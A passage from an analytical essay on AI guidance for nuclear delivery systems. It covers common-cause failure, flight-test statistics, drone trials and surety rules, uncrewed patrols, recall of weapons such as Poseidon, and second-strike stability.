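Now suppose that AI guidance raises each weapon's chance of arriving to 0.85 but adds a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that stops all ten. The expected number of arrivals rises slightly, to 0.95 × 8.5, or about 8.1, so an official who looked only at averages would approve the change. But the chance that none arrives rises to one in twenty, roughly half a million times what it was.

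This is a common-cause failure, in which one flaw disables many weapons at once. The numbers are invented, but they show how the value of the new guidance depends on what the weapons are for. The table adds a third force, which has the old guidance in five weapons and the new guidance in five.

| Guidance | Expected arrivals | Chance that at least eight arrive | Chance that at least three arrive | Chance that none arrives |
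|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old in all ten | 8.0 | 68% | 99.99% | 1 in 10 million |
| New in all ten | 8.1 | 78% | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| Five of each | 8.0 | 71% | 99.7% | 1 in 62,000 |

On these figures, the new guidance suits an attacker who needs at least eight weapons to arrive, perhaps to destroy eight missile silos. It is worse than the old guidance for a state that wants a dependable second strike and needs only three weapons to arrive for a terrible retaliation.

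The mixed force removes most of the danger of total failure, but only if its two halves are different. That is harder to arrange than it sounds, because two guidance systems from rival companies may still depend on the same maps, chip or training images.

The figure of one in ten million is too optimistic because weapons in a real arsenal do not fail independently. Design faults have affected many weapons at once even without AI. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which ran deeper than its crews set it to and had two kinds of unreliable detonator. The navy had tested it very little before the war, partly to save money, and took until late 1943 to correct the main faults. In the 1960s American engineers found that a safety device in the W47, a warhead for Polaris missiles, could stick and prevent an explosion. The fault may have affected most warheads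 of one version.

Weapons can also share a weakness in something outside them, such as a satellite network. Ukraine had been getting better at shooting down jet-powered drones, but disruptions to the Starlink satellite network threatened that progress in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). A nuclear weapon that needed a particular satellite network for updates in flight would be vulnerable in the same way.

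AI could make common-cause failure more or less likely. Machine parts vary a little and wear at different rates, so they tend to fail at different times. Copies of a program are identical, so if one misidentifies a snow-covered coastline, the rest probably will too. But software doesn't corrode, and engineers can correct a known error in every weapon. They have to find the error before a war, though, and errors are harder to find in a neural network.

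The United States would have a lot at stake in any such flaw. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who directs the Navy office responsible for the Trident II missile, told Congress that the ballistic-missile submarines armed with it carry about 70 per cent of the country's deployed nuclear warheads (Wolfe, 2026, *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). Britain's entire nuclear force uses the same missile. A later version, due from 2039, will combine proven parts such as rocket motors with redesigned electronics and guidance. Wolfe does not describe the new guidance as AI, and it may well be conventional. But a mistake in it could eventually affect most of America's deployed warheads and all of Britain's.

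### How many flights are enough

Showing that a weapon rarely fails takes many test flights. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* flights in a row without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A weapon with a 1 per cent failure rate would complete 299 flights without a failure about 5 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, testers therefore need about 300 flights with no failures, or 473 if one fails.

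No nuclear missile has flown nearly that often in one unchanged version. Trident II has one of the best published records. Four launches in September 2025 brought the US Navy's count of successful flights to 197 (Crew-Kelly, 2025, *Successful Trident II D5 Life Extension (D5LE) Launches Demonstrate Continued Readiness*). Wolfe gave the same total in April 2026, although his statement dates the latest flight to April 2025.

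An unbroken run of 197 successes would show, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below about 1.5 per cent. But the Navy's total leaves out Trident's failures, which include British test launches in 2016 and 2024. With three failures in 200 flights, testers could show only that the rate was below about 4 per cent. The flights also span nearly four decades and more than one version of the missile, which received new electronics in a life extension that reached the fleet in 2017. At Trident's average of about five successful flights a year, 300 successful flights would take about 60 years.

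The land-based Minuteman III also has a long test record. *ICBM test launch verifies system reliability* (Minot Daily News, 2026) gives the name of the 17 November 2026 test as Glory Trip 257. That number doesn't show how many earlier flights succeeded. The Air Force conducts several such tests a year, partly to check that old missiles still work and partly to measure their accuracy (Cook, 2026, *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*). Minuteman III has served for more than five decades, though its planners originally expected ten years.

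Demanding a 1 per cent failure rate from AI guidance would be unfair if deterrence doesn't need it. Fourteen flawless flights are enough to show that a weapon fails less than 20 per cent of the time, and a state could afford that many. A threat to retaliate with weapons that work four times in five is still very frightening.

But fourteen flights would reveal little about a shared flaw that appears only in certain conditions. Ruling out a flaw that affects 5 per cent of the situations a force might face takes 59 flawless trials, each in a different situation, because repeating a flight in the same clear weather adds almost nothing. A low failure rate also does not show how often a weapon flies somewhere dangerous instead of falling harmlessly into the sea. Showing that this happens less than once in a million flights would take about three million trials, so flight tests alone could not establish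 it.

The setting of a test matters more for machine-learning software than for a ballistic missile. Trident tests take place over a broad area of the Atlantic, on a schedule, after officials have warned ships and aircraft to keep away. The physics of ballistic flight is much the same anywhere, so engineers can learn a good deal from these tests about a flight to another continent. If they tested a program that navigates by recognising hills and rivers, they would learn only that it recognises the ones on the test route.

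Each software change also makes it uncertain how many earlier test results still apply. Engineers who replace a valve can often argue that the rest of the missile is unaffected, but retraining a neural network may change how it responds to scenes it previously handled correctly.

### Simulation and cheaper flights

A simulator can fly a virtual missile thousands of times overnight, and commercial developers already rely heavily on simulation. Hennings Haahr of Applied Intuition UK, which is developing software for drone swarms, told Janes in 2026 that simulation was key to speeding up the work. The company also flies real aircraft, including a swarm of eight in a British test that April.

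Three hundred successful simulated flights show only that the weapon is reliable in the simulator. If the modellers leave out an effect, such as the way fresh snow changes the look of a forest, it will be missing from every simulated flight. Hruby and Miller accept that some training data for nuclear systems will have to be simulated because real data is scarce. They give the example of early-warning software, which might learn to recognise a little-tested missile from a physical model of its burning fuel. The physics behind such a model is well understood, but nobody has comparable equations for what an enemy will do to confuse a sensor.

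Simulation is better at finding failures than at proving there are none. Testers can run the software through unlikely combinations of bad weather, damaged sensors and false signals, and each failure they find is useful even if they misjudge how often it would happen. They can then check the worst cases with real flights.

Those real flights may become cheaper. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, has used a commercial AI model and 3D printing to develop Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon encounters on the way to its target. The agency's administrator says in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) that the method can deliver systems at a fraction of the usual time and cost, though he has an obvious interest in its success. Even so, low-cost vehicles could make some kinds of flight test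 much more common.

Aires Tide's measurements of heat and vibration let engineers check that components will survive the journey and make their simulations more realistic. They provide no direct evidence about whether guidance software chooses a sensible route. Getting that evidence would require a test vehicle that carries the actual software and sensors.

For some tests, engineers could carry the guidance equipment on an ordinary aircraft instead of a missile, flying over many landscapes in different seasons and comparing its position estimates with the aircraft's true position. This would make a few hundred navigation trials affordable. But the aircraft could not reproduce the speed of a glide vehicle or the stress of a rocket launch, and no peacetime flight would cross the defended territory where the weapon was meant to go.

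### Hit rates in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine ought to provide the best evidence, since both sides use drones in enormous numbers and some of them steer themselves for part of the flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Her estimate is not a published count of flights, so outsiders cannot check whether the drones with autonomous navigation faced different targets or jamming, or had different pilots, from those without it. No hit rate for AI-guided drones based on a public flight log appears to exist for 2025 or 2026.

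The available figures measure how often air defences stop missiles and drones. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that Ukraine's interception rate against Russian air attacks rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March 2026, which the defence ministry credited to new and improved air defences. *Меньше 10% украинских БпЛА могут пробить российскую оборону, пишет AP*, a Ukrainian summary by Ракурс of an Associated Press report from August 2026, cites analysts who estimate that fewer than 10 per cent of Ukrainian missiles and drones can get through Russian defences. The Ukrainian rate comes from a government at war, and the estimate for Russia comes from outside analysts. Neither figure separates weapons with AI from weapons without it, and a drone that gets past the defences may still miss its target.

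Even so, the Ukrainian series shows how quickly a measured reliability can go out of date. If the figures are right, the share of Russian weapons that got past the defenders fell by half in three months, though the weapons themselves may not have become any worse. A nuclear weapon's chance of getting through would also depend on an opponent who keeps improving, and its owner could not measure that chance in combat.

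Investigators can learn more about the software from wreckage, though only one attack at a time. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the remains of this drone and several others. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that they believe they can prove Russia lets AI choose the final target. If they are right, the drone got near a target and failed in the last moments. Investigators can't work out a success rate from wreckage, because they don't know how many such drones Russia has launched.

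### Trials and laboratory tests

In January 2026 a small drone over a test range at Karlskoga in Sweden detected several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, then flew to it and dropped an explosive on it. The drone was BAE Systems' ALMA, with software from the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems. According to Internetua's *Без втручання людей* (2026), the strike received wide attention only in September, and the company's press release about the event had not mentioned it.

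No person chose the vehicle, but people had set the mission and its limits, and a pilot stood by throughout without having to step in. Amir (2026) points out in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone also relied on a map drawn by people. The data link never dropped, so the trial did not show how the drone would behave if it lost contact.

The trial shows that a small aircraft can carry software able to find, rank and attack a target. It is very weak evidence of reliability, because one success in one attempt rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for Trident.

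A test in Florida the same month was only a little better in this respect. *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, the manufacturer Auterion's account in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that one operator directed three drones to three separate targets at once and all three hit. Three hits out of three are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent. Even that bound assumes the trials were independent, but these drones ran the same software at the same place and time.

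Laboratory studies offer more trials but less realism. Many concern general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can reason about a situation instead of only recognising objects in it. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) tested such models on simulated drone missions. Of seven models accessed through an online service, three passed nine missions out of ten. Three smaller models run on a laptop failed most of theirs, mainly through their own errors. Two of the small models passed a test of staying inside a permitted area because the server refused their commands to leave it. A simple rule thus made up for the models' mistakes, and designers of nuclear weapons would probably want many such rules.

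Slow decisions are also a problem for fast missiles. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) reports decision times of about four to seventeen seconds for models run on a small computer of the kind a drone can carry. At the speed Gerasimov gave for Burevestnik, a missile covers more than four kilometres in seventeen seconds. The delay would hardly matter for a torpedo that takes days to cross an ocean.

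Larger models tend to make better decisions but take longer to make them. In the simulated flights reported in *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026), a model with 1.8 billion parameters completed 80 per cent of its missions on limited hardware. A model with 11 billion parameters took more than 31 seconds on average to respond, which was too slow to navigate in real time. The smaller model relied on a fast, conventional control program to keep the drone stable while the model computed its response.

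The most comprehensive assessment is *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, published in November 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. It concludes that general-purpose AI still can't match human drone operators. Small, narrow models respond quickly but can't handle many of the complex decisions in battle. Larger models can, but they are too slow for many tasks, and developers haven't yet shown that they decide reliably when conditions vary. GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years for models as capable as today's best to fit on most drones. It advises the American military to keep training large numbers of pilots. Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* likewise finds that drones still need significant involvement from pilots, though their autonomy is improving.

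### From drones to nuclear weapons

Some of these limits would matter less for a nuclear weapon. Small drones lack the space and power for the best chips, but a bomber or a torpedo the size of Poseidon has plenty of both. GovAI expects militaries to put sophisticated autonomy first on small numbers of large, expensive systems, and nuclear delivery systems fit that description. Most nuclear targets are also stationary. A weapon aimed at a city doesn't have to tell an armoured engineering vehicle from a lorry, and a large warhead makes precision less important, as with Poseidon.

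The electronics are harder to transfer, because nuclear missiles need chips that can withstand radiation and the chips in most drones were not designed to. Wolfe told Congress that the American industry making radiation-hardened chips is ageing and depends on single suppliers for critical parts. A state that wanted powerful AI on a nuclear missile might have to wait for a hardened chip, or accept one that could fail near another nuclear explosion.

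AI-guided systems for delivering weapons of mass destruction are also brittle in unfamiliar conditions, and armies are also tempted to use them despite this. GovAI expects armies to field imperfect autonomous systems, especially for tasks where mistakes have minor consequences. A cheap drone that fails half the time may be an excellent weapon, because its owner can send another. But a state retaliating after a nuclear attack may have only a few weapons left and no time to learn from the first one that misses.

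Drone developers can also improve their software using daily combat recordings, which nuclear forces do not have. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, stresses the advantage of updating algorithms within a day from current data. A model trained for the desert can adapt to a city in that time, according to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель* (2026). If nuclear forces updated a weapon's software that quickly during a crisis, they would be deploying it with almost no flight tests of the new version. An enemy who had corrupted the new data could also disable the whole force when its owner most needed it.

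## Preventing a nuclear strike nobody ordered

Most guidance faults would make a nuclear weapon miss its target or fall into the sea. A worse fault could release a weapon, or carry one across a border, when nobody had decided to fight. The "never" half of the always/never demand is that this must not happen, and critics of uncrewed nuclear aircraft and submarines doubt that software can meet that requirement.

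### What surety requires

The US Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2020) lists the four surety standards that American designers work to. They require "positive measures" to stop a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear explosion, to stop anyone from deliberately arming or releasing it without a proper order, to stop anyone or anything from arming or releasing it by mistake, and to keep it secure. Positive measures can be almost anything that helps, and an older Department of Defense manual lists design features, safety rules, physical security and coded controls.

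People are also a safeguard. The US Air Force's Two-Person Concept requires at least two authorised people to be present during any task in certain areas, so that nobody can carry out an unauthorised procedure on a weapon alone.

The Air Force also sets numerical limits. In normal conditions, the chance that faults will take a ground-based missile through its launch sequence must be below one in a trillion over the missile's lifetime. The chance that an aircraft will accidentally drop a locked weapon must be below one in a million over the lifetime of each weapon station, where the weapon hangs. Each time somebody unlocks the weapon, the limit for an accidental drop is one in a thousand.

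Testing the first of these limits would take about three trillion trials, so engineers have to calculate such figures instead, typically by multiplying the small chances that separate safeguards fail. This is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, so a software flaw that could disable several of them would invalidate the result. The limits also cover only accidental faults and failures, not those an enemy causes deliberately.

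### The case against uncrewed patrols

Horowitz and colleagues set out the main argument in 2019. An aircraft or submarine on patrol carries a live weapon before anyone has decided to use it, whereas a missile leaves its silo after that decision. Without a crew, nobody on board can disable the weapon, so control depends on radio links and software, which can fail or be attacked. They conclude that leaders who sent out an uncrewed patrol would have "effectively delegated the decision to start nuclear war" to a mixture of communications and automation.

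A missile in a silo also holds a live warhead for years before anyone decides to use it, but the silo stays in one place with guards around it. A patrol exposes the weapon to bad weather, mechanical failure and foreign borders for thousands of hours. If a state kept four armed aircraft in the air at all times, they would fly a total of about 35,000 hours a year. At a loss rate of one aircraft per 100,000 flying hours, which is respectable for a military aircraft, the state would lose an aircraft and its weapons about every three years.

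The United States had this problem with crewed bombers. In January 1966 a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain, and in January 1968 another crashed near Thule in Greenland. Each was carrying four hydrogen bombs. Both times, conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but the bombs' safety devices prevented a nuclear explosion. The United States ended the flights later in 1968. Long armed patrols are therefore dangerous with or without a crew.

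Some delivery vehicles would raise the same worry as a patrol. Horowitz and colleagues point out that launching a vehicle doesn't mean an attack has begun if the vehicle can loiter until it receives a separate order to strike. A Poseidon is designed as a torpedo, but if one were left waiting on the seabed, its owners would have put a live weapon in the sea before deciding to use it.

On an American bomber with more than one crew member, two people must normally consent to the use of a nuclear weapon, each working a separate control, and the controls must be physically apart. The aircraft must also alert the crew if a weapon unlocks or starts to arm without a command. An uncrewed aircraft would have to send that alert to a ground station, where people could respond only while the link was working.

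But a crew can't always intervene. At Thule, a fire filled the cabin with smoke, the crew bailed out, and the bomber crashed with nobody at the controls. The requirement for two people on board also has exceptions. The US Air Force allows some multi-crew aircraft to fly in combat with one person if ground staff change the consent arrangements before take-off.

A crew can also misuse a weapon, which is partly why the two-person rule exists. Removing the crew eliminates the risk of a rogue pilot. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted agents could control them. This would make an unordered strike less likely only if those agents, and the engineers who maintain the software, were more trustworthy than the crews they replaced.

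Control of a nuclear-armed drone depends on the locks on its weapons as well as on its radio links and software. Many American nuclear bombs have a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming the bomb until the code arrives through the chain of command. A drone that lost its radio link would still be carrying locked bombs. Its owners would have lost custody of a nuclear weapon, which is very serious, but they would not have handed the drone the decision to start a war.

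There are two reasons not to rely too much on the lock. Other states may use weaker locks or none, and they publish little on the subject. The US Air Force also requires aircraft designers to assume in safety evaluations that the lock is already open, and to meet the numerical limits anyway.

### The drone that came down in Iran

In December 2011 Iranian television showed an American RQ-170, a stealth reconnaissance drone, apparently almost intact. Iran said its electronic warfare specialists had taken control of the aircraft and brought it down, but American officials said it had malfunctioned. Horowitz and colleagues use the case to show that encrypted links, and software that sends a drone home when it loses contact, cannot always guarantee control.

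Neither government has published enough evidence to settle the matter. Hruby and Miller note that false satellite-positioning signals can alter a drone's flight path, so the Iranian account is possible in principle. If the drone had been on a nuclear patrol, its owner would have lost a nuclear weapon over hostile territory and might not know whether the cause was a failure on its own side or enemy interference.

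The RQ-170 case is good evidence that a state can lose an advanced drone to an adversary, but weaker evidence about unordered strikes, because the drone carried no weapon and its designers did not have to meet nuclear surety standards. It is also impossible to tell from a single loss how often such losses happen.

American officials reportedly considered sending people into Iran to recover or destroy the drone, but decided against it. If the drone had been carrying two nuclear bombs, they would have been under far more pressure to go in, and Iran might have mistaken the raid for the start of a war. The bombs could have caused a conflict without exploding, which is a more likely danger than a drone attacking a city by itself.

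### Hackers and third parties

Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a crewed bomber also runs on software that could be hacked, but argue that a person on board could disconnect critical systems by hand if the software malfunctioned. An intruder might get into an uncrewed aircraft through its radio link. Even without a link, the intruder could reach the aircraft on the ground or hide malicious code in its maintenance software.

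Hacking is the modern route to catalytic escalation. In the worst case, a hacker takes over one state's nuclear-armed drone and uses it to attack another state, which then retaliates against the drone's owner. Horowitz and colleagues consider this one of the less likely outcomes. One reason is that a hacker who could steer the drone would still need the code that unlocks its bombs and the signal that begins arming them.

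A hacker who could only steer a drone might still do great harm. Suppose that during a crisis an intruder turned one state's armed drone towards its rival's capital. The rival's air defences would detect an aircraft of a type that carries nuclear weapons. The owner would say it had lost control, but it would say the same if it were attacking. A pilot on board could turn round, or at least answer the radio. The owner of a hijacked drone could do little to prove its good faith except help the rival shoot it down, and it might have only minutes to offer that help.

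### Missiles, mistakes and the wish for control

Nuclear states have relied for decades on ballistic missiles, which they cannot control after launch. Defenders of uncrewed systems can cite this precedent against people who object to AI guidance only because nobody can supervise the weapon in flight. The precedent is a weak defense of uncrewed patrols, because people launch a ballistic missile only after deciding to attack, whereas a patrol begins before anyone has made that decision.

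Existing missiles also carry some of the risk that critics fear from new ones. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Russian missiles reportedly revert automatically to their wartime targets in the United States if launched without a flight plan. American missiles were reportedly aimed at the open ocean in peacetime. If both reports are right, a default setting in fairly simple software could determine whether an accidentally launched missile destroys an American city or lands in the ocean.

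Crews make mistakes as well. Horowitz writes that "tired, angry, or undertrained humans make mistakes that cost lives", and that algorithms might reduce them. In August 2007 a B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana carrying six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that airmen had loaded by mistake. The crew didn't know, and nobody noticed the error for about 36 hours. An automated check of the warheads could well have prevented the flight. But people would also load the weapons onto a drone, so removing the crew would not prevent this kind of error.

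Horowitz puts more weight on what militaries want. They like full control of their weapons, especially those that can kill on a vast scale, and leaders don't like to limit their own options in a crisis. Above all, he argues, militaries want systems that work, and a system with serious safety flaws doesn't work. He therefore expects most countries to avoid uncrewed nuclear platforms if they think the platforms would reduce their control. Russia is the exception, which he calls "admittedly a large caveat".

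This is a sensible forecast about most states, but it depends on how well they judge their own control. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people first overrate a new technology, then often underrate it once it has improved, and with luck eventually judge it about right. Even a military that cared a great deal about control could adopt a flawed system while overrating the technology, because it believed the system was safe. The forecast also gives little reassurance about a state that has already decided to accept the risk, since its drones would be just as easy to lose.

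### The recall dilemma

A radio link to a weapon after launch lets its owners recall or redirect it, but an adversary might also use the link to hack the weapon. Cutting the link prevents that but makes recall impossible. The weapon still wouldn't be fully safe from hackers, because malicious code might have been aboard since the last maintenance check.

The danger of a forged message depends partly on which orders the link can carry. An adversary might cause a strike if the link can carry an order to attack, but could at most disarm the weapon if it can carry only orders to return or shut down. Limiting the link to those orders would be much safer for everybody else, but it might frighten the owner, because one stolen code could put the whole retaliatory force at risk.

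American rules already make a nuclear strike easier to stop than to start while the weapon is still aboard an aircraft or in a silo. The US Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) requires two distinct human actions to launch or release a weapon, but only one to withdraw consent. A command to make the weapon safe takes priority over every other message. However, the rules treat launch and release as irreversible, so they offer no way to stop a weapon already in flight.

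Designers can also choose what a weapon does when it receives no orders. In the late 1950s, American bombers could take off on a warning and fly towards the Soviet Union, but had to turn back at a set point unless they received an order to continue. A bomber with a broken radio would therefore turn back. An uncrewed aircraft could follow the same rule.

This works much less well for a weapon meant to retaliate after its owner's capital and transmitters are gone. If the weapon returns home when it loses contact, an enemy can prevent retaliation by destroying or jamming the transmitters. Programming it to attack instead means that a radio fault could cause a strike nobody ordered. Better software does not change the fact that the safest default for preventing an accident is the worst one for a state that fears losing its second strike.

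Poseidon makes the dilemma worse because it is slow. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need about 41 hours to cover the 2,900 nautical miles from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, to New York. The table gives travel times from this and two other starting points that Horowitz and colleagues considered, at top speed and at half that speed, which Poseidon might use to make less noise.

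| Starting point | Nautical miles to New York | Hours at 70 knots | Hours at 35 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Bermuda | 750 | 11 | 21 |
| Denmark Strait | 2,900 | 41 | 83 |
| Bear Island, in the Barents Sea | 4,000 | 57 | 114 |

A ballistic missile would arrive within about half an hour, before diplomats had time to do anything. A Poseidon torpedo launched by Russia from the Denmark Strait would take 41 hours, and a war could end in that time. If Russia and its adversary agreed to a ceasefire 20 hours after the launch, the torpedo would be roughly halfway, with 1,500 nautical miles and 21 hours still to go.

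If Russia could recall the Poseidon torpedo, the ceasefire might hold. If not, its leaders would have to either warn the Americans that it was heading for New York or say nothing and let it explode. A warning would give the Americans time to evacuate people and hunt for the torpedo, but they might well decide that the ceasefire was over. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that a Poseidon without recall would seriously limit Russia's ability to negotiate an end to a war. This is the most persuasive reason for proposals to ban nuclear weapons that nobody can recall.

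A recall order might fail even if the torpedo were designed to accept one. Radio waves travel badly through seawater, so a torpedo running deep and fast might have to slow down or rise towards the surface to receive messages. The Russian government would also need a working transmitter after two days of nuclear war. Launching from near Bermuda would shorten the period of danger to about 11 hours, but the submarine would first have to get much closer to American defences.

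### What the US Air Force has said about crews

The US Air Force has been wary of uncrewed nuclear aircraft for more than a decade. In its 2013 plan for remotely piloted aircraft, which Horowitz and colleagues quote, it wrote that nuclear strike "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and that even with safeguards it might not consider using uncrewed aircraft for such strikes.

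In September 2016, General Robin Rand said he preferred to keep people in the cockpit of the Air Force's new bomber, the B-21 Raider. Rand commanded Air Force Global Strike Command, which is responsible for American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. *Air Force Wants to Keep Man in the Loop with B-21 Raider* (Seck, 2016) quotes him as saying "I like the man in the loop", particularly for missions with nuclear weapons, though he qualified this with "if you had to pin me down".

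In the latest known proposal, a 2025 memo, General Thomas Bussiere, then head of the same command, recommended a crew of one pilot and one weapon systems officer for the B-21. The existing B-2 bomber has two pilots. TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities* takes the recommendation as a hint that software will do more of the flying. In the passages of the memo that National Security Journal reproduces, Bussiere justifies the change by the range of skills the crew will need, from flying to managing sensors, and not by nuclear safety. Two people would still be aboard to work the separate consent controls.

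In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on starting and ending nuclear use. An uncrewed bomber could arguably satisfy that promise, because a remote pilot on the ground is also a human in the loop. The Air Force's commitment to crews is a separate choice, and Horowitz and colleagues warn that countries less sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack may choose differently.

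### Safety rules for nuclear software

The US Air Force software manual applies to programs that help target, arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon, or make it safe. No chapter covers machine learning, so a designer who wanted to use a neural network would have to make it comply with rules meant for ordinary code.

Some of those rules would cause little trouble. Software must not rewrite its own instructions, which would probably rule out a network that kept learning during a mission but not one that engineers had trained and then frozen. Programs that make a weapon safe must not use methods that make the order of their operations unpredictable. A frozen network could perhaps comply with that rule too, because engineers can make it always give the same output for the same input.

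Auditing is a bigger obstacle, because independent examiners have to evaluate the software from its source code, which should be "intelligible and easily audited", even if another program generated it. The code that runs a neural network is short and readable, but the trained numbers that determine most of its behaviour are not. The manual counts data files and settings as software if they affect how the weapon operates, so examiners would presumably have to audit these numbers too.

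The rules on navigation matter most for AI guidance. Before a guided missile's warhead can explode, the system must confirm that the missile is heading for an authorised target. The US Air Force requires the weapon to prevent a nuclear explosion if the system cannot confirm this. The chance of a false confirmation must be below one in a thousand per missile. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence through trials alone would take about 3,000 trials without an error.

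A separate, simple program could make this check while a neural network steered, much as a server blocked AI models from flying simulated drones out of a permitted area. If the network steered towards the wrong country, the program would keep the warhead from exploding. This is probably the most promising way to combine AI guidance with surety.

However, the simple program needs the missile's position. A state might want AI guidance because an enemy can jam satellite signals, and then the network that recognises the ground below could be the best source of position on board. If the checking program relied on the same network, it would repeat the network's mistakes. It would need another source, such as instruments that measure the missile's acceleration, that is accurate enough to reveal a serious error.

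The Air Force also forbids its programme offices to put nuclear-critical software into service through continuous delivery, the common commercial practice of releasing frequent small updates, because doing so would bypass the independent examiners. The daily retraining that drone makers advertise would therefore break the present rules for American nuclear weapons.

Those rules may change. In June 2025, more than 80 specialists from the Air Force, industry and other agencies met for three days to rewrite the software manual. *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, the Air Force's own account by Segura, gives "emerging technology" as one reason for this and other updates but does not mention AI. The Air Force expected to publish the new manual later that year, but in July 2026 its website still had the 2022 version.

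## Surviving a first strike and getting past defences

The United States can accept strict rules for nuclear software partly because it always has missile submarines hidden at sea. A government may weigh the risks differently if it expects to lose most of its weapons in a surprise attack and fears that the enemy could shoot down the few it had left. The best argument that AI guidance would make war less likely is that such a government could buy weapons that stay out of reach for longer or steer round defences. Once its leaders were sure they could retaliate, they would have less reason to fire early in a crisis.

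Horowitz and colleagues accept much of this for long-endurance drones, provided the drones can survive. Serim is more confident. In the commentary *Drone technology and the future of nuclear weapons*, Serim writes that AI-enabled drones would help nuclear forces penetrate defences "reliably and efficiently" and would strengthen a second strike, but offers no data for either claim.

### Would a secure state hold its fire?

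Schelling's model gives some support to the idea that security calms a state. He assumed that both sides had the same chance of carrying out a successful surprise attack. If the chances differ, a state does better to wait as long as

*P* < (1 − *Qh*) / (1 + (*R* − *Q*)*h*)

Here *Q* is the state's own chance of success, *R* is its rival's, *h* is still the value of a successful attack, and *P* is still the risk of an unprovoked one. If *h* is 0.5 and each side starts with a 0.8 chance of success, both wait as long as *P* is below 0.6. If one side then deploys weapons that survive better, cutting its rival's chance to 0.4, that side waits at any *P* below 0.75 and the rival at any *P* below about 0.67.

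Both sides become calmer, but the owner gains more than the rival. If the new weapons patrol without crews, the rival may also come to think an unordered attack is more likely. In this example, if its estimate of *P* rose by more than seven percentage points, the rival would be closer to striking first than it was before. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a weapon could reassure its owner while frightening others.

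Governments have been slower to relax than the model predicts. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how a state that doubts its second-strike capability may diversify its forces or adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing when its sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. Yet the United States, which has most of its deployed warheads on submarines, keeps the option of firing its land-based missiles on warning. Outside analysts describe Russia's policy in similar terms. American officials suspect that China is moving toward the same policy, and a retired Chinese missile officer said in 2020 that his country could retaliate before an enemy's weapons arrived.

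The American case suggests why one secure weapon may not be enough. Submarines at sea do not protect missiles in silos, so commanders still face pressure to use the silo missiles before they lose them. A state that added uncrewed patrols to a vulnerable missile force would have the same problem unless it also took those missiles off alert. The patrols would reassure a state most if they replaced its exposed weapons instead of adding to them.

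States that are sure of their nuclear deterrent may also feel freer to start smaller conflicts. Horowitz and colleagues cite this idea, the political scientist Glenn Snyder's "stability-instability paradox". If Poseidon convinced the Kremlin that nobody could disarm Russia, Russian leaders might have less reason to launch early but feel more confident about confronting their neighbours.

### Weeks in the air, months at sea

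Endurance looks like the clearest advantage of uncrewed aircraft. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues wrote that B-2 bomber crews had flown missions of up to 40 hours, and cited an 80-hour flight by an uncrewed aircraft. They gave 64 days as the record for an aircraft that could refuel in the air. The table updates these figures and adds a submarine.

| Craft | People aboard | Longest reported time out | Source of power |
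|---|---|---|---|
| B-2 bomber | Two | About 44 hours, in 2001 | Fuel from tanker aircraft |
| Orion drone | None | 80 hours, in 2014 | Fuel carried from take-off |
| Cessna 172 | Two | 64 days, in 1958–59 | Fuel from a lorry on the ground |
| Zephyr drone | None | 67 days, in 2025 | Sunlight |
| British missile submarine | A full crew | More than 200 days | Nuclear reactor |

The 80-hour flight is the most relevant of these figures for a weapon-carrying drone, even though the Cessna and Zephyr flew for longer. The Cessna, a light aircraft that circled over the Nevada desert and hoisted up fuel from a lorry driving beneath it, had two men aboard, so its flight is a weak precedent for uncrewed ones. It shows that an engine can run for two months, although deposits in the engine eventually cut its power so much that the men had to land. Zephyr is uncrewed, but it weighs about as much as a person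 and could not lift a nuclear bomb.

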